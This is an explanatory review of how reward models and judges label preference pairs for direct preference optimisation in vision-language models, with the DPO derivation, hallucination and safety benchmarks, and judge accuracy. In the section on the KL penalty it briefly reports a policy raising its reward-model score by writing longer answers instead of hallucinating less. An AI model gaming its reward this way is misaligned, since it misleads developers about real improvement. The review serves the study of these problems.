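# Using reward models to build preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, and the effect on hallucination and safety in vision-language models

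## What are reward models, preference pairs and direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text-only models. Later that year, other researchers adapted it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They mainly hoped to stop these models from describing things that are not in the image.

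A vision-language model typically has three parts (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *HII-DPO*). A vision encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. A language decoder then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The decoder is a large language model, which has already learned which words tend to go together. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination to these learned associations. For example, the word "sink" becomes likely after "kitchen", whether or not the photograph shows a sink.

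### Invented objects and harmful help

A hallucination is content in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. The simplest case is an invented object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) show captions that mention a bottle, a beverage and a condiment that are not in the pictures. In the models they tested, roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most common categories in MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs that developers had used to build much of the training data.

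Yang and colleagues tested the influence of the scene more directly. They masked objects out of photographs, used an object detector to check that no trace of them remained, and asked models to describe the results. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 used in many of these experiments, mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions. This is far higher than the everyday rate would be, because the test set contains only images on which several models had already failed. Still, the result shows that the surroundings can be enough to make a model mention an object that isn't there.

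A measure that counts only object errors misses more than half of the errors that annotators found in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin, phrase by phrase. Invented or mistaken objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20.3% and wrong numbers for 16.5%. The rest involved attributes, actions and other errors.

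The other fault is unsafe output, which is an answer that helps with a harmful request or is itself harmful, such as one that is abusive about a person in a photograph. Images make harmful requests harder to recognise. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a homemade bomb and types "List the steps for making the object shown here." The text is harmless on its own, and the picture would be harmless in a news report, but together they form a request that the model should decline. A model that lists the steps may have identified the object correctly, so eliminating hallucination would not by itself prevent this unsafe output.

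### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers usually teach a vision-language model to answer questions by training it to imitate example answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, argue that this imitation is a cause of hallucination. The people or programs that write the examples do not know what the model can make out in the image, so a model that copies their confident answers learns to guess. Yu and colleagues add that imitation gives the model no examples of what not to write. Comparisons between two answers do provide such examples, and Rafailov and colleagues note that they are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

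To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ (here the image and the question together) has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

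where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. With equal scores the choice is a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. Scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. An answer that scores 4 for one photograph isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 for another. The derivation of DPO depends on the fact that only score differences matter.

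The model is also a simplification, because it does not allow ties and reduces an answer's quality to one number. Yu and colleagues report that annotators often cannot agree on how to rank two long answers with different strengths and flaws.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Its developers start from a set of human comparisons, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, and adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average of

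$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower.

Sun and colleagues built an early reward model for answers about images. They sampled answers from their own vision-language model and paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. They told annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any. The reward model was a copy of the vision-language model with a new final layer, which turned the network's representation of the last token into a single number instead of predicting the next word. Such a reward model is one kind of judge, the general term for any model that scores or ranks answers.

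### Deriving DPO

Before DPO, the standard way to use a reward model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, which the literature calls the policy $\pi$, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

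averaged over the prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much a given departure costs.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. When a policy's answers differ greatly from these, it can find bad answers that score well. Sun and colleagues saw this with their plain reward model when the policy raised its score by writing longer answers instead of hallucinating less.

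RLHF works, but it is expensive and often unstable, since the policy has to keep generating answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same optimum without the loop. Their argument begins with a known result about the objective above. Written out, and divided by $-\beta$, maximising it is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

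Now define a new distribution over answers,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to minimise into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

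The optimal policy is the reference model with its answers reweighted by their reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 1.6. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

This formula is exact and, taken directly, nearly useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ answers of a hundred tokens each. The step that makes DPO possible is to turn the formula round and solve it for the reward:

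$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is the probability of a human preference in terms of two models whose probabilities a computer can calculate. One can then fit the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, to the comparisons just as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the average of

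$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big).$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred answer, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. $\Delta_l$ is the same log-ratio for the dispreferred answer.

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model, and each is a sum over the answer's tokens. Every token counts equally, including the many that are the same in both answers or have nothing to do with the image. For their corrected answers, Yu and colleagues instead gave extra weight to the corrected phrases.

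In theory, the change of variables loses very little generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The equivalence with RLHF depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct and on training reaching the optimum, and a finite set of pairs guarantees neither. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue in text, with models of up to six billion parameters.

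### Where the labels come from

DPO trains the policy without a separate network to score its answers, which is why people often describe it as needing no reward model. But the loss requires each pair to be labelled already, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one. A person or an automated method has to choose between them beforehand, and a reward model can do this.

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and human annotators mark the better one. In *RLHF-V*, people rewrite the false phrases in an answer, and the corrected text becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. A model can also take the annotators' place, and the loss stays the same.

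In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to build preference pairs. It receives the image, the question, a correct answer and the model's response, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. The policy generates several responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest estimate becomes the chosen answer and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer, provided that the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 50%. DPO then trains on the pairs alone, and the classifier is not used again until the next round of data. Yang and colleagues (2026) use an object detector instead of a learned quality score. The detector checks which of the objects mentioned in a sentence are in the picture, and a sentence with an invented object becomes the rejected half of a pair.

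A typical experiment of this kind involves two rewards. The first is a score that a separate model, the judge, gives each response before training. The second is DPO's implicit reward, which is computed from the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities and changes at every training step. Under DPO's derivation, the implicit reward reflects the preferences of whatever produced the labels. When a judge replaces human annotators, DPO therefore fits the judge's preferences, which may differ from human ones.

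The standard DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers in a pair, not the gap between their scores. A pair that a judge scored 5 points apart would therefore enter the loss in the same way as a pair scored 0.05 points apart, unless the rule for forming pairs takes the gap into account.

### One pair, worked through

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$ for LLaVA models. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is therefore 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for every preference pair.

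Suppose that partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its original probability and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its own. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. These fairly large changes in probability change the loss only modestly, because $\beta$ shrinks every log-ratio by a factor of ten.

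The gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ sets the strength of the push. It starts at 0.5 and is 0.38 in the example. If the policy ordered the answers wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, the factor would be 0.62. At a margin of 5 it would be under 0.01 and the pair would have almost no further effect, but with this $\beta$ the two log-ratios would have to differ by 50 to reach that margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

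The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer would be less probable than before training.

### Measuring hallucination and unsafe output

A falling DPO loss shows that the policy is fitting its preference labels, but not whether it hallucinates less. Most of the evidence on hallucination comes from four benchmarks. Object HalBench, AMBER and POPE check a model's answers against labels of what is in the picture, while MMHal-Bench uses a grading model to score each answer. The difference matters because a grading model can share the weaknesses of the judge that labelled the training pairs, whereas object labels have different weaknesses.

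In Object HalBench, a model describes MSCOCO photographs in detail, and the evaluation compares the objects it mentions with labels from human annotators. The *RLHF-V* version, by Yu and colleagues, uses eight different prompts to make the result more stable. They report two rates, both derived from an older metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance): the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, and the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated. In their 2023 tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 46.3% on the first and 22.6% on the second.

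CHAIR is sensitive to answer length. In the study that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of image. The average answer grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, even though the model was the same. Training that only shortens a model's answers can therefore make it look more truthful.

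AMBER guards against this to some extent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and labelled the visible objects, including background ones such as the floor. The prompt is simply "Describe this image." A program picks out the nouns, discards those that are not on the benchmark's master list of objects, and computes four figures:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image
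- Cover, the share of the image's labelled objects that the description mentions
- Hal, the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of things people expected models to imagine in that image.

Cover is a useful check on Hal, which can't show on its own which model is more truthful. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, had a worse Hal than Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba (30.7% against 23.6%). But GPT-4V also mentioned more of the objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a smaller share of its mentions was false. AMBER also has yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what they look like or are doing, and whether two of them touch.

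POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists entirely of yes/no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half concern objects that are present. Li and colleagues choose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last set is adversarial because it exploits the associations that cause models to make mistakes. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) says the full benchmark has 27,000 questions, from 500 images in each of three datasets. Yes/no answers are easy to score, but the F1 score can be misleading. MultiModal-GPT, an early model that answered "yes" to almost every question, got 50% accuracy on the random questions, no better than chance, but an F1 score of 67%.

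*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still used POPE in September 2026, alongside a similar test on another set of photographs. POPE is narrow because it tests only yes/no answers. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own longer descriptions, so a gain on POPE may not carry over to free text.

Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench for that reason. It has 96 open-ended questions in eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the picture. A typical trick question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle that is parked and has no rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. A text-only version of GPT-4 grades the responses using the question, the names of the objects in the image and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues report that,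 for the responses of two models, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination.

In the *RLHF-V* experiments, Yu and colleagues took a less favourable view, judging that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text it receives describes the image incompletely. They had humans determine the hallucination rate instead. GPT-4 can mistake a true detail for an invention if the text omits it. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can score well. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so at a rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction, and small differences between methods mean little.

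The common measure of unsafe outputs is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The rate depends on which requests are chosen and whether vague or half-finished answers count as compliance. Reports also differ in whether they give the rate or a relative change. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project that collected human preference annotations for vision-language models, reports a 57% reduction in unsafe behaviour. A reduction of that proportion could take an attack success rate from 70% to 30% or from 7% to 3%. A model that declined every request would have a rate of zero, so the rate should be reported alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

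## Which judges compare answers about images, and how often are they right?

A judge labels a preference pair by scoring each answer separately or by picking the better one. Judges differ in their inputs and in the source of their preferences, and both affect which mistakes they can detect.

### How a judge produces a score

The easiest judge to set up is a general vision-language model with a written rubric in its prompt. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V this way to label answers to 82,400 instructions. At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answered each instruction. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four answers together. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer fits the image) and ethical considerations, and gave reasons for its ratings. The labelling cost about $0.004 per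 instruction.

The answer with the higher average rating counted as the better one, but an average can hide the fault that matters most. An answer rated 3 for faithfulness to the image and 5 on the other two criteria beats one rated 4 on all three. Li and colleagues also suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced GPT-4V's judgement of its faithfulness, because the two sets of scores had very similar distributions.

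A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one by fitting the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a linear head, a final layer that outputs a score instead of the next token. This was a similar approach to that of Sun and colleagues (2023). They trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 190,000 comparisons, about 70% of which included images. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so training could change how the model weighed visual information but not how it encoded the image.

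That loss teaches the model to rank answers, so a large gap between two scores doesn't necessarily mean that one answer is false. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers to a geometry question that both reach the correct result, π/4. One scores 5.86 and the other scores −15.5, and the second answer's stated fault is that it keeps repeating the word "wait". Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 21 points means that a person would prefer the lower-scoring answer about once in two billion comparisons, which is more confidence than any set of human judgements could justify about a matter of style.

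CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores an answer by its similarity to the image. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training on captioned images brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. For an image $v$ and an answer $y$, with image vector $f(v)$ and text vector $g(y)$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(v,y) = \frac{f(v)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(v)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}.$$

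This score takes little compute, but it ignores the question and human preferences. It is also a single number for the whole answer, so an invented object in a long and otherwise accurate description may hardly change it. The original text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. The median answer in VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons, is 99 words long, so a developer would have to cut an answer of that length short or score it in pieces.

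A text-only reward model receives the question and the answer but not the image. Such judges can be very good at comparing text. One listed by Wang and colleagues scores 93.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark of text-only comparisons, against 90.1% for their own model. But if an answer mentions a sink in a photograph of a kitchen, a text-only judge cannot check whether the sink is there. It is better suited to judging safety, because instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the image shows. A developer can add a written description of the image, as Sun and colleagues did for the grader in MMHal-Bench, but the judge can then check only what the description mentions.

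### MM-RLHF's critique-based reward model

A judge can also write a critique of an answer before scoring it. *MM-RLHF* builds such a judge from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open vision-language model from 2024. The judge has two output layers, or heads. The critique head, which is the model's ordinary language layer, writes an assessment of the answer. The scoring head then computes a number from the image, question, answer and critique.

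More than 50 human annotators wrote the critiques used for training. Over two months, they scored answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked the answers to each question, and explained their reasons in writing. Questions that called for long answers took them more than eight minutes each on average. They wrote a correct answer if all the existing ones were equally poor, and made a worse one by adding errors if all were equally good. They produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs.

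The annotators' reasons were accurate but terse, and the researchers found them poor material for training a model to write critiques. They therefore had GPT-4o expand each reason, with strict instructions not to add speculation of its own. The critique head learns to reproduce the expanded critique $c$ of an answer $y$, one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y).$$

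Here $c_t$ is the critique's token number $t$, and $c_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The scoring head learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critiques as an additional input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big),$$

where $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the critiques of the preferred and the dispreferred answer. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

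During training, the scoring head receives the expanded human critiques because the model's own would be unreliable early on. Once the judge is in use, no human critiques are available, so the scoring head depends on the critique head's output. A mistake in the critique can then lead directly to a wrong score.

The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset:

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Prompts with every pair correct | Safety pairs ranked correctly |
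|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 74% | 50% | 72% |
| Scoring head alone, no critiques | 75% | 50% | 69% |
| Trained on the annotators' original reasons | 79% | 57% | 69% |
| Trained on the expanded critiques (final model) | 85% | 67% | 66% |
| Final model, given human critiques during the test | 93% | 87% | 69% |

Learning to write critiques raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. The last row suggests that most of the remaining mistakes come from the critique, since the same scoring head did much better with a human critique. That row is an upper bound rather than a realistic result, though, because a human critique may come close to stating the verdict. Sampling several critiques and averaging the scores made the judge slightly worse, because the sample occasionally included an inaccurate critique.

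Critiques did not help the model judge safety. The final model ranked 66% of the safety pairs correctly, fewer than the version without critiques, and human critiques raised this only to 69%. The published percentages imply that the sample contained six safety prompts, which is too few for firm conclusions. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven, because the test pairs came from the same annotators and question pool as the reward model's training data.

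### Accuracy on difficult pairs

An earlier and harder test, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,250 pairs, of which 749 are about hallucination, 318 about reasoning and 183 about general requests. The hallucination and general pairs come from existing preference datasets, including RLHF-V, which people labelled, and VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, which models labelled. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers kept a pair only if every model was wrong in at least two of its three judgements.

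This left 3,785 pairs, which Li and colleagues inspected by hand. They removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both answers were wrong or differed only in style, and pairs with poor images, leaving 932. They do not say how many of the removed pairs had wrong labels, but most pairs on which all four models disagreed with the dataset's label were unsuitable for testing a judge.

The scores below are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and the average gives the three categories equal weight. The first five rows come from Li and colleagues, and the last two come from the developers of those two judges.

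| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 |

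Several of these judges score below the 50% expected from random guessing, and much of this is due to how the pairs were selected. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models used to filter the pairs, so the benchmark consists largely of pairs that it had already got wrong. On randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%.

The error rate a developer should expect depends on how similar the two answers are, so neither figure applies to every case. If both answers come from the same model and differ in one small detail, the figure for the hard pairs may be the better guide.

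Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at basic visual perception. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs where the error was about whether an object was present. Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of those where the error was about recognition, such as reading text or identifying a scene. On reasoning pairs, the average error rate was 41.8%.

The comparison is not like for like, because the reasoning pairs did not go through the filter. Commercial models wrote those answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them. The results show that even large judges can miss perceptual errors, but not that judges find perception harder than reasoning on ordinary pairs.

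Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not always improve accuracy. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 60.3% to 62.7%, but using five votes lowered the averages of two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B by 2.6. Voting amplifies whichever verdict the judge already gives more often. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair, a majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

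Training a model to judge helped more. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained on judgements written by GPT-4o. The variant that scores each answer separately reached 52.9%, 14.7 points above the untrained model. The variant that compares two answers directly gained 9.2 points. Separate scoring worked better on hallucination, and direct comparison on reasoning. These figures cover only the pairs for which a score could be extracted from the separate-scoring judge's output.

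MM-RLHF's reward model has the same base model and shows a similar pattern. Training raised its accuracy on hallucination from about 20% to 50%, but left its accuracy on reasoning almost unchanged. *MM-RLHF* describes the model as comparable to GPT-4o or better on both benchmarks. It is better on the paper's own 170 pairs, but trails GPT-4o by about 11 points on VL-RewardBench.

Skywork-VL Reward, with only seven billion parameters, scored 80.0% on hallucination, higher than any commercial model that Wang and colleagues list. Its base model scored 42.0% on hallucination and 63.0% on reasoning, so training it as a judge nearly doubled its accuracy on hallucination and slightly lowered it on reasoning. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the material, because the RLAIF-V dataset is in Skywork's training data and is also a source of the benchmark's hallucination pairs. Wang and colleagues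 removed duplicates among their training sources, but they report no check for overlap with the benchmark in the main text.

Li and colleagues had six judges each pick the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. The judges that did better on VL-RewardBench also picked better answers, with correlations above 0.9 for both of the models that wrote the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. However, six judges is a small sample, and a strong model can pick the right option on an exam question by solving it, which may not help it notice when a description mentions an object that isn't in the image.

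### Ordinary pairs and safety

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench* from 5,211 pairs of answers, without selecting for pairs that other judges had got wrong. The pairs cover correctness in long answers, human preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For the long answers, two models picked at random from a group of six responded to each prompt, and three annotators assessed the responses. Subject experts handled the knowledge and mathematics questions. Each judge received the image, the prompt and both answers in random order, and had to choose the better answer.

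Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. The judges were much more accurate on short answers than on long ones. The best judges reached 87.2% on short questions about images, where the wrong answer is a wrong option or number. When they had to tell a correct long answer from an incorrect one, none exceeded 63.5%.

The long answers are detailed captions and responses to open-ended requests, much like those developers use to train models against hallucination. People also find them hard to judge. In pilot rounds, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. After Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the figure rose to 75%.

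The safety category contains two quite different tests. In the bias test, a prompt shows a person and asks, for example, whether he or she is rich or poor. The correct answer is "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in 94.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.8% and GPT-4o in 74.8%. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was close to chance at 52.0%. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 20.9%, far below chance, which means it usually favoured a guess over the correct answer.

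The toxicity test pairs a meme with the question of whether it is mean, and the judge has to pick the correct answer from "yes" and "no". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 60.6%, and several open models scored at or near 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was strong on bias but scored only 58.2% on toxicity, so a single safety score would be a poor guide to a judge's performance.

Neither test measures whether a judge can tell when a model should refuse, which matters most when training a model to decline harmful requests. Yasunaga and colleagues leave refusals and the identification of harmful responses to future work. A judge could do well on both tests and still prefer an answer that explains how to make a bomb shown in the image, or reward a refusal when the request was harmless.

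All of these scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that on a later successor benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the strongest judge reaches 75% to 80%, while people score over 90%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 72% on the original benchmark, because the new one covers answers that mix text with images, including image editing. They do indicate that stronger models are still less accurate than people.

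### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers usually checked a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators. For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues took 200 random comparisons from the whole dataset and another 200 from its red-team portion, which contains requests meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of the general comparisons, as often as people agreed with each other. On the red-team comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can reliably stand in for human annotators.

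The results support only the weaker claim that replacing one of two annotators with GPT-4V would not have made disagreements noticeably more frequent. With 200 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so the two-point lead on red-team comparisons could easily be due to chance.

To see why agreement is not accuracy, suppose that every comparison has a correct answer and that two people make their mistakes independently, each being right with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

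$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.76, \qquad a \approx 0.86.$$

Each person is then wrong about 14% of the pairs. A judge that agrees with such a person on 76% of pairs could be right on as few as 62% of pairs or as many as 90%. It is right on 62% if it repeats all of the person's mistakes, because 14 of the 76 percentage points are then shared errors. It is right on 90% if it chooses correctly wherever the person is wrong, because those 14 points are then added to the 76.

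GPT-4V and the annotators quite likely make some of the same mistakes, because both a model and a hurried reader can prefer a fluent, detailed description even if one of the details is false. The annotators also compared the overall quality of the answers, so their agreement with GPT-4V does not show how well either detects hallucination.

The choice of pairs may also have made agreement easier. GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5 and those of the weakest model in the pool 2.35, so random pairs from this pool will include many with an obvious winner. A bias towards its own style would also explain GPT-4V's high marks for its own answers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it could stand in for human annotators. In the disagreements they examined, GPT-4V had misjudged what was in the image or given contradictory reasons.

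### Testing whether the verdict depends on the image

A judge can sometimes pick the right answer without using the image. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that in curated pairs the visually correct answer is usually also the more fluent one, so high accuracy could come from the text alone. They cite *When Vision-Language Models Judge without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), in which adding the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. Those judges also tended to favour the more informative of two answers, even when it contradicted the image. This bias would be especially harmful in a judge meant to reduce hallucination, because an invented detail makes an answer look more informative.

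Removing the image is only a crude test of whether a judge uses what the image shows. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when a blank image replaced the original, but in only 57% when an unrelated image did. A judge's verdict can evidently be more sensitive to a missing image than to an unrelated one.

A more precise test edits the image so that the correct verdict changes. Suppose that a bar in a chart stands at 40, and that a written solution puts it at 60. The solution is wrong. If the experimenter redraws the bar at 60 and leaves the text alone, the solution becomes right, and a judge that relies on the chart should change its verdict. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of cases in which the verdict changes, minus the share in which it changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image:

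$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}.$$

A judge that makes no use of the image scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1.

Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a judge with a low score may have used the image but misread the edit. To distinguish this from ignoring the image, they add a test on the unedited picture. The judge scores the correct solution and the false one, and the detection rate $D$ is the share of cases in which the correct solution gets the higher score. The two solutions are equally plausible as text, so a judge that ignored the image could exceed 50% only by luck.

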